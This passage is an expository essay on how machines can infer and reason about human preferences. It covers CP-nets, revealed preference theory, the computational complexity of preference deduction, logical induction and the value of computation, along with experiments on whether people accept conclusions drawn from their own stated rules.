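Someone still has to decide which respects matter. The Encyclopedia's example is a man who prefers red wine to white, though not if the red is poisoned and the white isn't. If the machine's list of features includes poison, the two glasses differ in something besides colour and his preference doesn't apply. If the list leaves poison out, the machine will treat the glasses as equal in every other way and hand him the red. (Some logicians read the phrase as "other things being normal", which would exclude poisoned wine without anyone having to list it, but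 then somebody has to say what is normal.)

A single statement of this kind ranks few pairs, but chaining several together ranks many more. Ten yes-or-no features distinguish 1,024 flats, which form 523,776 pairs. Ruth's remark about balconies covers only the 512 pairs that differ in the balcony and nothing else. If she made one such statement for each of the ten features, they would cover 5,120 pairs directly, and a machine could chain them to rank 58,025 pairs, about 11% of the total. In every other pair, each flat is better than its rival in some way, and statements about single features don't determine which advantage matters more.

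### Conditional preferences and single changes

A person's preference about one feature of an outcome often depends on its other features. A CP-net (conditional preference network) records such preferences compactly. For each feature, the person names its parents, which are the other features that affect her preference about it. She then ranks the feature's possible values for each combination of its parents' values, other things being equal.

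The smallest example in Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2004), *CP-nets*, is a dinner with two features, soup and wine. The diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup. She wants white wine with fish soup and red wine with vegetable soup.

Does she prefer fish soup with red wine to vegetable soup with white wine? The two dinners differ in both features, so none of her statements compares them directly. But a machine can get from one to the other by changing a single feature at a time:

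1. Start with vegetable soup and white wine.
2. Change the wine to red. This is an improvement, because she prefers red wine with vegetable soup.
3. Change the soup to fish. This is an improvement too, because she prefers fish soup whatever the wine.

So she prefers fish soup with red wine to vegetable soup with red wine, even though she prefers white with fish. Changing the red to white then gives the best dinner. Her statements therefore rank all four dinners, from best to worst: fish soup with white wine, fish soup with red, vegetable soup with red, and vegetable soup with white.

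The diner never said that soup matters more than wine, but her statements imply that the wrong soup is worse than the wrong wine. Boutilier and colleagues found this somewhat surprising. In a CP-net, a preference about a parent always takes priority over a preference about something that depends on it. A machine may thus deduce a priority that the person didn't realise she was stating and might not agree with.

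With a third feature, the ranking is no longer complete. Suppose the diner prefers meat to fish as a main course, and wants fish soup before meat but vegetable soup before fish. Her wine still depends on the soup. These five statements rank 27 of the 28 pairs of dinners that can be formed from the eight possible dinners. The unranked pair is meat with vegetable soup and white wine, and fish with vegetable soup and red wine. In the meat dinner both the soup and the wine are wrong, while in the fish dinner only the main course is. Her statements imply that a wrong main course is worse than a wrong soup alone or a wrong wine alone, but they don't settle whether it is worse than both together.

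Boutilier and colleagues proved that this method of single changes gives exactly the right answers. If a chain of improvements leads from one dinner to another, every ranking that fits the diner's statements puts the second dinner higher. If no such chain exists, and no feature depends on itself, even indirectly, then some ranking that fits her statements puts the second dinner lower. So when the machine can't rank a pair under that condition, it's because her statements leave the order open. Finding the best dinner is quick, because one can choose the main course first, then the soup, then the wine. Comparing two given dinners can take far more computation, as *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009) notes.

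Indifference needs more care. Suppose someone doesn't mind whether his jacket is black or white, but wants his trousers to match it. This sounds perfectly sensible. Read strictly as "other things equal", however, the statements contradict each other:

- A black jacket with black trousers is better than a black jacket with white trousers.
- A black jacket with white trousers is exactly as good as a white jacket with white trousers, since he doesn't mind about the jacket.
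- A white jacket with white trousers is better than a white jacket with black trousers.
- A white jacket with black trousers is exactly as good as a black jacket with black trousers, which brings the chain back to where it started.

No ranking fits all of this. He probably meant that he doesn't mind which matching outfit he wears, and Boutilier and colleagues suggest treating such features as a single feature. But a machine would need to know that he meant this.

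### What a record of purchases implies

A person's purchases also form a partial description of her wants, even if she has never stated them. Suppose Nadia spends her whole budget for coffees and pastries each week. In the first week coffees cost £1 and pastries £2, and she spends £14 on six coffees and four pastries. In the second week coffees cost £2 and pastries £1, and she spends £14 on four coffees and six pastries. In the third week both cost £1 and she has £10 to spend. What will she buy?

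Assume that her tastes stay the same, that she always prefers more to less, and that she spends the whole £10. She could then buy any of eleven baskets, from ten pastries and no coffees to ten coffees and no pastries. In the first week, seven coffees and three pastries would have cost £13, leaving her with £1. She bought six coffees and four pastries instead, so she must prefer that basket. In the third week six coffees and four pastries cost exactly £10, so she can afford them. Buying seven coffees and three pastries would therefore contradict her earlier choice.

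The same argument excludes eight, nine and ten coffees, and her purchases in the second week exclude three or fewer. She will therefore buy four, five or six coffees and spend the rest on pastries. Two weeks of records have reduced eleven possibilities to three without anyone asking her a question.

The economist Sydney Afriat proved the theorem behind this kind of argument in 1967. The theorem, as stated in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024), is that a record of purchases could come from someone who maximises a continuous and increasing utility function if and only if it contains no revealed preference cycle with a strict preference in it. Such a cycle is like the stamp collector's, except that it comes from purchases. For example, suppose Nadia had bought her two baskets in the opposite weeks, with more pastries when pastries were expensive.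 Each basket would have cost her £16 when she could have had the other for £14. She would have preferred each basket to the other, so no utility function could account for her purchases.

It is easy to see that a person who maximises a utility function will never produce such a cycle. The harder part is to show that a suitable utility function exists whenever the record has no cycle, which *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) describes as the main novelty of the theorem. Afriat's method assigns two numbers to each purchase *t*: a utility level *U<sub>t</sub>*, and a positive number *λ<sub>t</sub>* for how much utility an extra pound would have brought at the time. For every two purchases *s* and *t*, these numbers must satisfy

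*U<sub>t</sub>* − *U<sub>s</sub>* ≤ *λ<sub>s</sub>* × (cost of basket *t* at the prices of *s* − cost of basket *s* at the prices of *s*).

Nadia's record allows a simple solution in which both baskets have utility 14 and every *λ* is 1. Each basket would have cost £2 more than she spent in the other week, so the condition is that 0 is at most 2, which is true. The method then yields a utility function that assigns any basket its cost at the first week's prices or the second week's, whichever is lower. Six coffees and four pastries get 14, while seven coffees and three pastries get 13.

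Under this function, the best basket in the third week is five coffees and five pastries, with a utility of 15. But many other utility functions fit the record, and under some of them the best basket has four coffees or six. Only the range from four to six follows from the record. A machine that predicted five would be choosing one compatible function arbitrarily, as UTA does.

*The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis* (Varian, 1982) shows how to test a record of purchases, recover the preferences behind it and forecast new choices without assuming any particular formula for utility. To test a record, a computer lists the baskets the person could have afforded each time she bought something, chains these comparisons together and looks for a contradiction. Varian also worked out bounds on her other preferences. For any basket, even one she has never bought, the record implies that she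 must find some baskets better and others worse. A single purchase can leave these bounds very far apart, as *Empirical Revealed Preference* (Crawford and De Rock, 2013) illustrates, but they move closer together as the record grows.

*Revealed Price Preference* (2018) points out that when a person's purchases reveal no ranking between two baskets they have bought, some preference consistent with the whole record ranks the first higher, and another ranks the second higher. For example, in each of the first two weeks, the basket Nadia bought in the other week was £2 over her budget. She may prefer either basket, and no analysis of those two purchases alone could determine which.

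### What the deductions take for granted

All these methods assume that the list of criteria is complete, that the utility function has the right form, and that the recorded statements or choices reflect the person's preferences.

Daniel's scores cover only rent, commute and size, so a noisy bar below flat A wouldn't affect the proof that A is at least as good as B. The corresponding assumption for purchases, which economists call separability, is that Nadia's ranking of coffees and pastries doesn't depend on what else she buys. If a friend gave her a coffee machine in the second week, she may have bought fewer coffees because of the machine rather than the price. Crawford and De Rock consider separability a very strong but very useful assumption, since without it an economist could hardly study one market at a time.

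The form of the utility function matters at least as much. The agent assumed that Daniel takes a weighted average, so a good score on one criterion can make up for a bad score on another. He might instead judge a flat by its weakest point, because one serious fault is enough to make him miserable. The weakest scores of A, B and C are 4, 5 and 4, so his favourite would be B, which the agent ruled out as never better than A.

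If she dropped the assumption and relied only on the fact that higher scores are better, she could deduce nothing about any of the three flats, because each beats each of the others on at least one criterion. Almost everything she deduced about Daniel therefore came from combining his two remarks with a formula that he never agreed to. Varian's approach assumes much less about the form, which is partly why it often leaves wide bounds.

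A long enough record of purchases can sometimes show that an assumed form of utility function is wrong. Crawford and De Rock explain that economists have separate tests for many special forms. If a person's purchases pass Afriat's test but fail the stricter test for a special form, that form is wrong for her, although her choices are consistent. Passing the stricter test doesn't prove that the form is right, because other forms may fit the same purchases equally well.

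The statements themselves may be false, because people can easily misstate their preferences by accident. In the agent's calculation, "rent counts at least as much as commute" means one point of rent is worth at least as much to Daniel as one point of commute. If a point of rent stands for £10 a month and a point of commute for ten minutes each way, he might well disagree. But he probably didn't think about the scoring scale when he said rent mattered most to him.

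If a false statement in the file contradicts none of the others, the guarantees fail without anyone noticing. Suppose Daniel's true weights are 0.2 for rent, 0.2 for commute and 0.6 for size. Flat A is then worth 5 points to him and C is worth 7.6. He loses 2.6 points by choosing A, although the agent had calculated that he could lose at most 1.

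## How much computation does the deduction need?

Even if every statement in Daniel's file is true and the agent has the right formula for his utility, she still has to calculate what follows. The work required depends on the form of the statements, and ranges from a fraction of a second of computing to more than any computer could ever do.

Daniel's case needs little computation. Comparing two flats under unknown weights takes one linear program, and computers can solve linear programs in polynomial time, so the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If it grows as the cube, for example, doubling the criteria from 20 to 40 multiplies the work by eight. Testing every flat on the agency's list of 400 against every other would take 159,600 linear programs, or about 27 minutes at a hundredth of a second each.

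### Long chains

Conditional preferences can be much harder. To rank two outcomes in a CP-net, a machine looks for a chain of single changes that are all improvements, and the chain may be longer than the list of differences between the outcomes. Recall the diner who prefers meat to fish as a main course, fish soup before meat, vegetable soup before fish, white wine with fish soup and red wine with vegetable soup. Do her statements imply that she prefers meat with fish soup and red wine to fish with fish soup and white wine? The two dinners differ only in the main course and the wine, but the shortest chain has four changes:

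1. Change the soup to vegetable, which is an improvement because the main course is fish.
2. Change the wine to red, which now goes better with the soup.
3. Change the main course to meat.
4. Change the soup back to fish, which is an improvement because the main course is now meat.

A machine that started with the main course would immediately reach her favourite dinner. No further change improves on that dinner, so the machine would have to go back and try another route.

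Boutilier and colleagues give a method that avoids such dead ends when every feature has two possible values and depends directly on at most one other. It sets aside features that already have the right value and that no remaining feature depends on. It then changes a feature only if no remaining feature that depends on it can be improved. Each feature needs to change at most as many times as there are features, so twenty features need at most 400 changes. *Probabilistic Conditional Preference Networks* (2013) gives a faster test for these cases, with a running time proportional to the number of features. Some chains would take longer than that to write out, so a machine can sometimes establish that a chain exists without listing its steps.

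The comparison still takes polynomial time if each feature has only a few parents and the diagram of dependences has no loops, even ignoring the direction of the arrows. With such loops it can become NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. *Complexity Results for Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets* (2018) proves this for networks with at most three parents per feature. The chains can also become very long. If each of twenty features depends on all the earlier ones, Boutilier and colleagues' bound allows up to 1,048,575 changes, and it doubles with every further feature. They cite a construction in which the shortest chain does grow exponentially.

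### When dependences run in a circle

Someone may prefer meat to fish if the wine is red and fish to meat if it is white, while also preferring red wine with meat and white wine with fish. These preferences are consistent, although each choice depends on the other. In *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets*, Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues (2014) proved that comparing two outcomes is PSPACE-complete when a CP-net may contain such circular dependencies.

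PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A problem is PSPACE-complete if it belongs to this class and a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every other problem in the class. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE-complete problems have no fast method, but nobody has proved it.

Comparing dinners belongs to the class because the search needs little memory. A machine that always guessed the next change correctly would need to store only the current dinner and the target dinner. A standard theorem shows that a machine that can't guess this way needs only moderately more memory.

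Goldsmith and colleagues showed that the problem is among the hardest in the class by translating planning problems into it. In a planning problem, a robot, for example, must find a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. The researchers translated each action into a preference rule, so that a plan exists exactly when the rules imply that the goal is better than the start. A fast method for comparing outcomes in every CP-net would therefore solve all these planning problems quickly.

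A machine should first check whether the statements contradict each other, because it can deduce anything from contradictory statements. This check is also PSPACE-complete in general.

Some useful questions are much easier to answer. A machine can quickly check whether any single change would improve a given dinner. Finding the best dinner is also quick if no dependences form a circle, though *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022) notes that the problem is NP-hard in general.

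If there are no circles, a machine can also quickly sort a list into an order that contradicts none of the person's statements. For 400 flats with ten features each, Boutilier and colleagues' method takes on the order of 1.6 million steps, which a laptop can do easily. But the list will sometimes put one flat above another when the client's statements leave their order open, so not every position is a deduction about what she wants.

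### Questions that no program can always answer

However slow these methods are, they would all finish eventually. Other kinds of question are undecidable, meaning that no program can give the right answer in every case. The standard example is whether a given program will ever stop, which Nesov used as his analogy for wants.

Turing argued that no checker can correctly report, for every program, whether it stops. Suppose such a checker existed. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker reports. If the checker reports that the program stops, the program runs forever, and if the checker reports that it runs forever, it stops. Either way, the checker is wrong about this program.

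The same problem arises for preferences if a description may contain arbitrary programs. Let option A have utility 1 if a certain program ever stops and 0 if it doesn't, and let option B have utility 1/2. Ranking A against B then requires deciding whether the program stops, so no machine can rank every such pair. If the program stops, running it will eventually show that A is better. Running it can never show that B is better, although somebody might prove that the program doesn't stop.

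Ruth's wants about flats don't raise this problem, because a finite list of features gives a finite number of possible flats. A time limit also removes it, since running a program for a billion steps shows whether it stops within that many steps. The problem can arise for wants that refer to all numbers, an unlimited future, or the outcome of a process that nobody can run to its end.

### A bet on a digit of π

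A machine often has to act before it has finished a deduction, so it needs a way to express how likely each possible answer is. Suppose a bet costs £5 and pays £100 if the 10<sup>100</sup>th decimal digit of π is a 7. No one can compute that digit, but it seems reasonable to give each of the ten possible digits a probability of 10%, which makes the bet worth £10.

This is logical uncertainty, and ordinary probability theory does not allow for it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains why. If the digit is a 7, that fact follows logically from any statement, including "1 + 1 = 2". Probability theory requires a statement to be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so one would have to be as sure of the 7 as of 1 + 1 = 2, even before computing the digit.

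"Logical Induction" proposes treating probabilities as prices in a market. Each mathematical statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10%. The prices change from day to day while a slow process of deduction proves more theorems. Traders buy or sell based on the prices.

For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever. A trader could buy one share every day. Until the theorem was published, she would have some money at risk, but from then on she would gain 50 cents a day. Garrabrant and colleagues say a trader exploits the market when she can gain without limit while risking only a limited amount.

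The criterion in "Logical Induction" is that no efficiently computable trader can exploit the prices. A trader is efficiently computable if the time needed to compute its orders for day *n* grows at most polynomially with *n*. The paper also proves that a program can produce prices that meet the criterion. The program combines a growing number of possible traders into one, and each day it sets prices at which this combined trader can gain almost nothing by trading.

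In the long run, the price of every statement converges, to $1 if it is a theorem and to zero if the axioms refute it. Prices can also become accurate before proofs are found. If someone can quickly write down an endless series of theorems that are slow to prove, the price of the *n*th theorem on day *n* approaches $1 as *n* grows, however long the proofs are. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Ramanujan's conjectures after verifying enough of them. If there is no efficient way to predict certain remote digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

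None of this shows how good the price of a particular statement is today. The criterion guarantees only that an adviser's probabilities will be sensible eventually, which doesn't help a tenant who must sign on Friday. It would still hold if someone replaced the prices on the first million days with nonsense, because a trader can make only a limited profit in a limited time. The known bounds on how fast the prices improve are poor, and the program doesn't choose which questions to work on. Garrabrant and colleagues themselves call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

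### Acting on an unfinished deduction

The machine can sometimes rule out an option without finishing the calculation. Ruth's rule is to prefer the flat with the lowest monthly cost, and Station Road costs £1,050. Rent and travel for Canal Street already come to £995. If heating there can't cost less than £60, the total is at least £1,055, and the machine can rule the flat out before working out the actual heating bill of £110. Likewise, it can rule out any flat whose rent alone is over £1,050.

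If bounds don't settle the choice, another option may be good whatever the answer is. The mathematician who wants to leave her estate to a university if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and to a hospital if it is false, can't wait for a proof. Suppose the right recipient is worth 10 to her, the wrong one nothing, and a teaching hospital run by the university 9 in either case. She loses at most 1 by choosing the teaching hospital, whereas she could lose 10 by choosing either of the others. But if she is 98% confident in the conjecture, the university is better on average, with an expected value of 9.8. The teaching hospital has the highest expected value only if her confidence is between 10% and 90%.

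The remaining option is to keep computing. Eric Horvitz developed the theory of when this is worthwhile in the late 1980s and early 1990s, as did Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald. Under Russell and Wefald's definition, as given in *Learning to select computations* (2017), the value of a computation is how much the decision can be expected to improve if the machine performs it and then continues in the best way, minus the cost of computing. When no computation has a positive value, the machine should stop and act.

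Suppose rent and travel for the Dock Road flat come to £950 a month, and the machine thinks heating is equally likely to cost £70 or £130. The total is either £1,020 or £1,080, and the average is £1,050, the same as Station Road. Working out the heating cost from the floor plan has a 1/2 chance of showing that Dock Road is £30 a month cheaper. The expected gain over a year's lease is £180, so the calculation is worth doing only if it costs less than that.

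When there are many possible calculations, finding their exact value itself becomes intractable. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) describes the common shortcut of asking how much one would gain by doing a single calculation and then stopping.

This shortcut can fail when two calculations are useful only together. Suppose a flat in Quay Street costs £1,000 a month plus heating and water, each equally likely to be £20 or £60. Even if heating is £20, the expected total is £1,060, so Ruth would still take Station Road at £1,050. The shortcut therefore assigns no value to calculating the heating bill, and the machine stops. But if both bills are £20, which has probability 1/4, Quay Street saves her £10 a month. At £5 per calculation, the sensible plan is to calculate the heating bill first, and the water bill only if heating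 is £20. Over a year, this plan is expected to save £30 and cost £7.50.

Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, show how hard it can be to divide computing time even without uncertainty. In their example, a newspaper company has from midnight to 5 a.m. to improve the delivery routes in three cities, and it knows exactly what each hour of computing would save in each city. Its best plan is to spend three hours on the first city and two on the second, which saves 2.5 units. If it had until 6 a.m., its best plan would be to spend all six hours on the third city, which would save 4 units.

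Conitzer and Sandholm prove that this kind of problem is NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard but a computer can check a proposed plan quickly. It becomes easy if each further hour on a city brings less improvement than the hour before, but many algorithms don't meet this condition because they run for a while before producing any improvement. A machine therefore can't always work out the best use of its time before using it. Rough rules still help, and *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that planners with a one-step rule like the shortcut above have outperformed planners that don't weigh their computations.

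### How much further the machine gets

A machine can deduce much more from a person's wants than she can, but faster hardware helps less than one might expect. If the work doubles with every feature, a computer a million times faster can handle only about twenty more features in the same time. Better methods can help more, and Boutilier and colleagues describe ways of pruning the search that often greatly reduce the work. The hardness results concern the worst cases, so they don't show how often a real person's wants are that hard to reason about.

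An unfinished search also makes it harder to tell why a ranking is missing. If a complete search finds no chain between two dinners, and none of the dependences are circular, only the diner can supply the answer. But if the machine stopped searching after an hour, her statements may already settle the order. A machine that reports "no preference found" in both cases will sometimes ask her to decide something she has already decided, and her answer may contradict her earlier statements.

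## Do people accept what follows from their own wants?

Suppose the machine infers from Ruth's rule about monthly cost that she prefers Station Road to Canal Street, and she sees the result. She may accept it and sign for Station Road. She may decide that a garden is worth £55 a month and give up the rule. Or she may keep the rule, still prefer Canal Street, and give the agent a different answer next week.

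A valid deduction shows that she can't consistently hold the rule, accept the bills and prefer Canal Street, but it doesn't show which of the three she should give up. The decision theorist Itzhak Gilboa would leave that choice to her. *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020) discusses his definition, on which behaviour is rational for a person if she doesn't wish to change it after seeing an analysis of it. Experimenters have tried versions of this test, mostly with gambles, because the theory of gambles has exact rules and people often break them.

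### Savage changes his mind

In May 1952, during a lunch break at a symposium in Paris, the economist Maurice Allais put two imaginary choices to Leonard Savage, who was presenting his theory of rational choice there. The first is between Gambles 1 and 2, and the second between Gambles 3 and 4. Each gamble can be described as a lottery with 100 tickets.

| Ticket drawn | Gamble 1 | Gamble 2 | Gamble 3 | Gamble 4 |
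|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | nothing | $500,000 | nothing |
| 2 to 11 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 |
| 12 to 100 | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing | nothing |

Savage preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, as many people do. Gamble 1 makes them rich for certain. Gambles 3 and 4 are both long shots, but Gamble 4 has the bigger prize.

No assignment of utilities fits both answers. Let winning nothing have utility 0, $2,500,000 utility 1, and $500,000 utility *u*. Preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 means that *u* is greater than 0.10 + 0.89*u*, so 0.11*u* is greater than 0.10, but preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 means that 0.11*u* is less than 0.10.

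Savage later looked at the tickets one group at a time. Within each pair of gambles, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble he takes, so he could ignore them. On the other eleven tickets, the choice is the same in both pairs. Having preferred Gamble 1, he came to prefer Gamble 3 as well, and he wrote in 1954 that he had corrected an error, although he still felt drawn to his first answers. He relied on the sure-thing principle, the rule that outcomes shared by two options shouldn't affect the choice between them. Allais rejected this premise and thought the first answers perfectly reasonable for a prudent person, who may value certainty for its own sake.

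Kenneth MacCrimmon tested this on business people in 1968. They made their choices, read two written answers, one arguing for Savage's side and one for Allais's, and said which they found better. He then interviewed them, and their views shifted towards Savage's. But Mongin (2019) points out that the subjects may have mistaken the interviewer's attempts to clarify for attempts to persuade. To avoid this problem, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky replaced the interview with a second round of choices in 1974. Their 29 subjects chose between gambles without real money, read an argument for the answers they hadn't given, and chose again. The most common pattern was still to violate the sure-thing principle.

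*Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) cites a 2024 replication that came out the same way. Its 147 subjects played for real money. At first 60 of them broke the principle, and 32 of those complied after reading Savage's argument for it. The other 87 complied at first, but 33 of them broke the principle after reading Allais's argument against it, 31 in the way he had defended. The total number of violators went from 60 to 61.

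Arguments therefore changed many people's answers, but about equally in both directions. This matters for a machine that explains its deductions, because someone who accepts a conclusion after reading the case for it might have accepted the opposite if they had read the case for that instead. But the subjects didn't simply agree with whatever they read. Savage's argument persuaded 53% of its readers and Allais's 36%. Sixteen people also dropped the reverse pattern (Gambles 2 and 3), for which nobody has offered a good reason, and only two adopted it.

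### Endorsing a rule and breaking it

The arguments in those experiments came from outside, whereas Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, confronted people with rules they had chosen themselves. Their 110 subjects, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, first saw rules illustrated with coloured circles that stood for unknown lotteries. For each rule, they decided whether to let it choose for them or to choose for themselves, and either decision could determine what they earned. About 85% let each standard rule choose, but only about 10% did so for the opposite rules, such as one that gives C to a person who prefers A to B and B to C.

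The subjects then answered 33 questions about particular lotteries. People who had endorsed a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for people who hadn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Finally, Nielsen and Rehbeck showed the subjects each conflict between a rule and their choices. The subjects could change their choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was.

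| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency: give the same answer when the same question comes up again | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Irrelevant alternatives: if you pick A from A, B and C, pick A from A and B | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence: swapping one shared part of two lotteries for another changes nothing | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
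| Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery changes nothing | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance: take the lottery with the better chance of beating any given sum | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |

(In the remaining cases people changed both, or changed their choices and still broke the rule.)

The last three columns roughly match Ruth's three possible responses. When people resolved a conflict, they usually kept the rule, and Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that the original choices were often mistakes by the choosers' own standards. But people left over a third of the conflicts unresolved. Tiredness may explain some of this, since people left 31% of conflicts alone at their first opportunity for a given rule and 40% at their last, although that difference could be chance. The overall percentages also depend heavily on which questions the experimenters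 asked. Dominance and independence accounted for 290 of the 468 conflicts, and if every rule counted equally, the share of changed choices would be 57%.

A person might also change her choices just because a screen has told her that they break a rule. The opposite rules help check for this. In the laboratory, people who had endorsed an opposite rule and then broken it changed their choices to fit it in 20% of cases. Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran an online version with 500 people, using only the independence rule and its opposite. People changed their choices to fit the rule in 31% of conflicts, the same rate as for its opposite, so those online revisions are poor evidence that anybody had recognised a mistake.

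Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the laboratory data, taking into account that each person gave repeated answers. Only for transitivity and irrelevant alternatives did people change their choices to fit the standard rule reliably more often than to fit its opposite. There was little to compare for consistency, because only 5% of subjects had endorsed the opposite rule. The researchers also ran a new online experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 Americans. In it, 78% endorsed the standard rule and 51% endorsed its opposite, so at least 29% endorsed both, although the two contradict each other. People who broke the standard rule corrected 21% of their violations on average, and those who broke the opposite rule corrected 7%. In the laboratory, the figures were 71% and 17%.

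The difference between the rule and its opposite therefore remained, but most people online didn't revise their choices. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may not see how the more complicated rules apply to their choices. They also think many people simply reject the independence rule. A person could leave her choices unchanged for either reason. Even the good result for transitivity may be partly due to easy questions, since in two of the three tests one option was clearly better and a violation was probably a slip.

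*Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) examines decisions closer to ordinary life. The researchers asked 596 Cornell University students about imaginary retirement investments, showed them which of their answers conflicted, and let them reconsider. On average, the reconsidered choices agreed better with almost all the rules tested. The choices were hypothetical, and greater consistency doesn't show that the new answers were closer to what the students wanted. Still, the result weakens the claim that people reject these rules whenever they understand them.

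How experimenters introduce a rule may matter too. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) distinguishes experiments that introduce a rule abstractly and ask for endorsement first, as Nielsen and Rehbeck did, from those that confront people directly, as in the repetition with 147 subjects. People can easily accept an abstract rule before they know what they would have to give up. Ruth's rule about monthly cost was abstract in this sense because she stated it before she knew it would rule out the garden.

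A machine needs different rules for different deductions. It needs transitivity to infer new rankings of flats from the ones Ruth has given, and people seem fairly willing to follow that rule. It needs independence to calculate which risks she should take with her savings, because the theorem behind expected utility assumes it. The evidence that people accept the conclusions drawn from independence is much weaker.

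### Answers that depend on the question

So far we have assumed that people have preferences and sometimes choose against them. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic's *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions* (1971) reports three experiments whose results make this harder to believe. People chose between the two bets in each pair and later put a price on each bet separately. One bet had a high chance of winning, and the other had a larger prize. People who chose the bet with the higher chance of winning often put a higher price on the other one.

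Suppose Nadia can have either a safe bet, with a 90% chance of £10, or a long shot, with a 20% chance of £60. She chooses the safe bet. Asked for the lowest price at which she would sell each, she says £8 for the safe bet and £11 for the long shot. If those prices are right, she prefers £9 to the safe bet and the long shot to £9. By transitivity, she prefers the long shot to the safe bet, which contradicts her choice.

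If someone chooses a safe bet over a long shot but puts a higher price on the long shot, a machine that records both answers will find that no utility function fits them. If it records only her choice, it will recommend the safe bet, and if it records only her prices, it will recommend the long shot. Either recommendation follows validly from the recorded answers, which contain no contradiction that would reveal the problem.

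Lichtenstein and Slovic explained the reversals by suggesting that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win, here £60, and adjusting it downwards for the bet's other features. A choice between two bets has no such starting point, so the prize has less influence. As with choice and matching, pricing may be a poor measure of a settled preference, in which case the machine should trust the choices. But if people form a preference only when asked, neither the price nor the choice is the true answer.

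Experiments on market experience don't clearly settle which of these views is right. James Cox and David Grether reported in 1996 that violations of the standard theory disappeared in market-like experiments, where people faced competition and got feedback, as one would expect if people were gradually discovering what they wanted. But in 2009 Jacinto Braga and colleagues found that some kinds of market experience could also introduce new violations.

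The same doubt applies to the revision experiments. Nielsen and Rehbeck assume that a revised choice better reflects what a person wants, because she has more information when she makes it. That is plausible when the information concerns her own commitments. But the revision screen is another way of asking, and someone who thinks that questions produce preferences will say that it produced one more. (Whether very long reflection would make the answers converge is a further matter.)

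### From a belief to a preference

Savage changed his mind when he saw that his preferences broke a principle, but it isn't obvious how a belief like that turns into a new preference. The philosopher John Broome has asked whether people can reason their way to the preferences that rationality requires, and he doubts the usual account of how they do it.

Suppose Ruth prefers Mill Lane to Canal Street and Canal Street to Station Road, and believes that rationality requires transitive preferences. She can infer that rationality requires her to prefer Mill Lane to Station Road. But this conclusion is a belief about rationality, and she can hold it without having that preference, just as a man can believe that his fear of spiders is irrational and stay afraid. Broome complains that many writers describe what rationality requires and then assume that knowing a requirement is enough to satisfy it.

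Dietrich and colleagues argue that Savage's reasoning avoids this objection because none of its premises is about rationality. He thought about what he would win on each ticket. Once he saw that only eleven tickets mattered, and that they offered the same choice as before, his earlier preference carried over to the second pair of gambles. On this account, people can reason with preferences as long as they reason about the options and not about their own consistency.

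This affects how a machine should explain itself more than what it should calculate. If it tells Ruth that she must prefer Station Road to be consistent with her rule about monthly cost, she may believe it without coming to prefer Station Road. If it shows her the two sets of bills, she can see what she would be paying for and form a preference about that. The short chains of exchanges in Belahcene and colleagues' office example work the same way, since the client judges each exchange for herself. A ranking that she can't come to hold in any such way would still follow from her statements, but it would be strange to call it something she wants.

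### Is there a consistent agent inside?

Economists who advise on policy need to know what is good for people whose choices conflict. Behavioural welfare economists usually treat some choices as errors and look for the preferences a person would have shown without those errors. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, for example, count a decision as bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

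Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden objected in 2016 that this assumes each person contains a consistent agent whose wants ordinary psychology merely distorts. They denied that there is any psychological evidence for such an agent. For example, a customer might pick cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. Even with perfect attention, information, reasoning and self-control, he may still feel like eating whichever is in front. He need not have overlooked or miscalculated anything, so neither choice has to be a mistake.

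Dietrich and colleagues, who include Sugden, add that an inconsistency doesn't show which of someone's preferences is wrong. Showing that requires finding a fault in how she formed a particular preference. They don't think Savage's case helps, because he found a reason of his own to change his mind, and that gives an economist no method for finding errors in other people's choices.

The best reply does not assume an inner agent. In 2009 Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed that an economist should rank one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, however the options are presented. If the customer never takes a stale roll when cake or fruit is available, cake and fruit both rank above the roll. Neither ranks above the other, because he takes each on some days. The method resembles necessary preference, except that the ranking must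 hold across possible situations rather than compatible utility functions.

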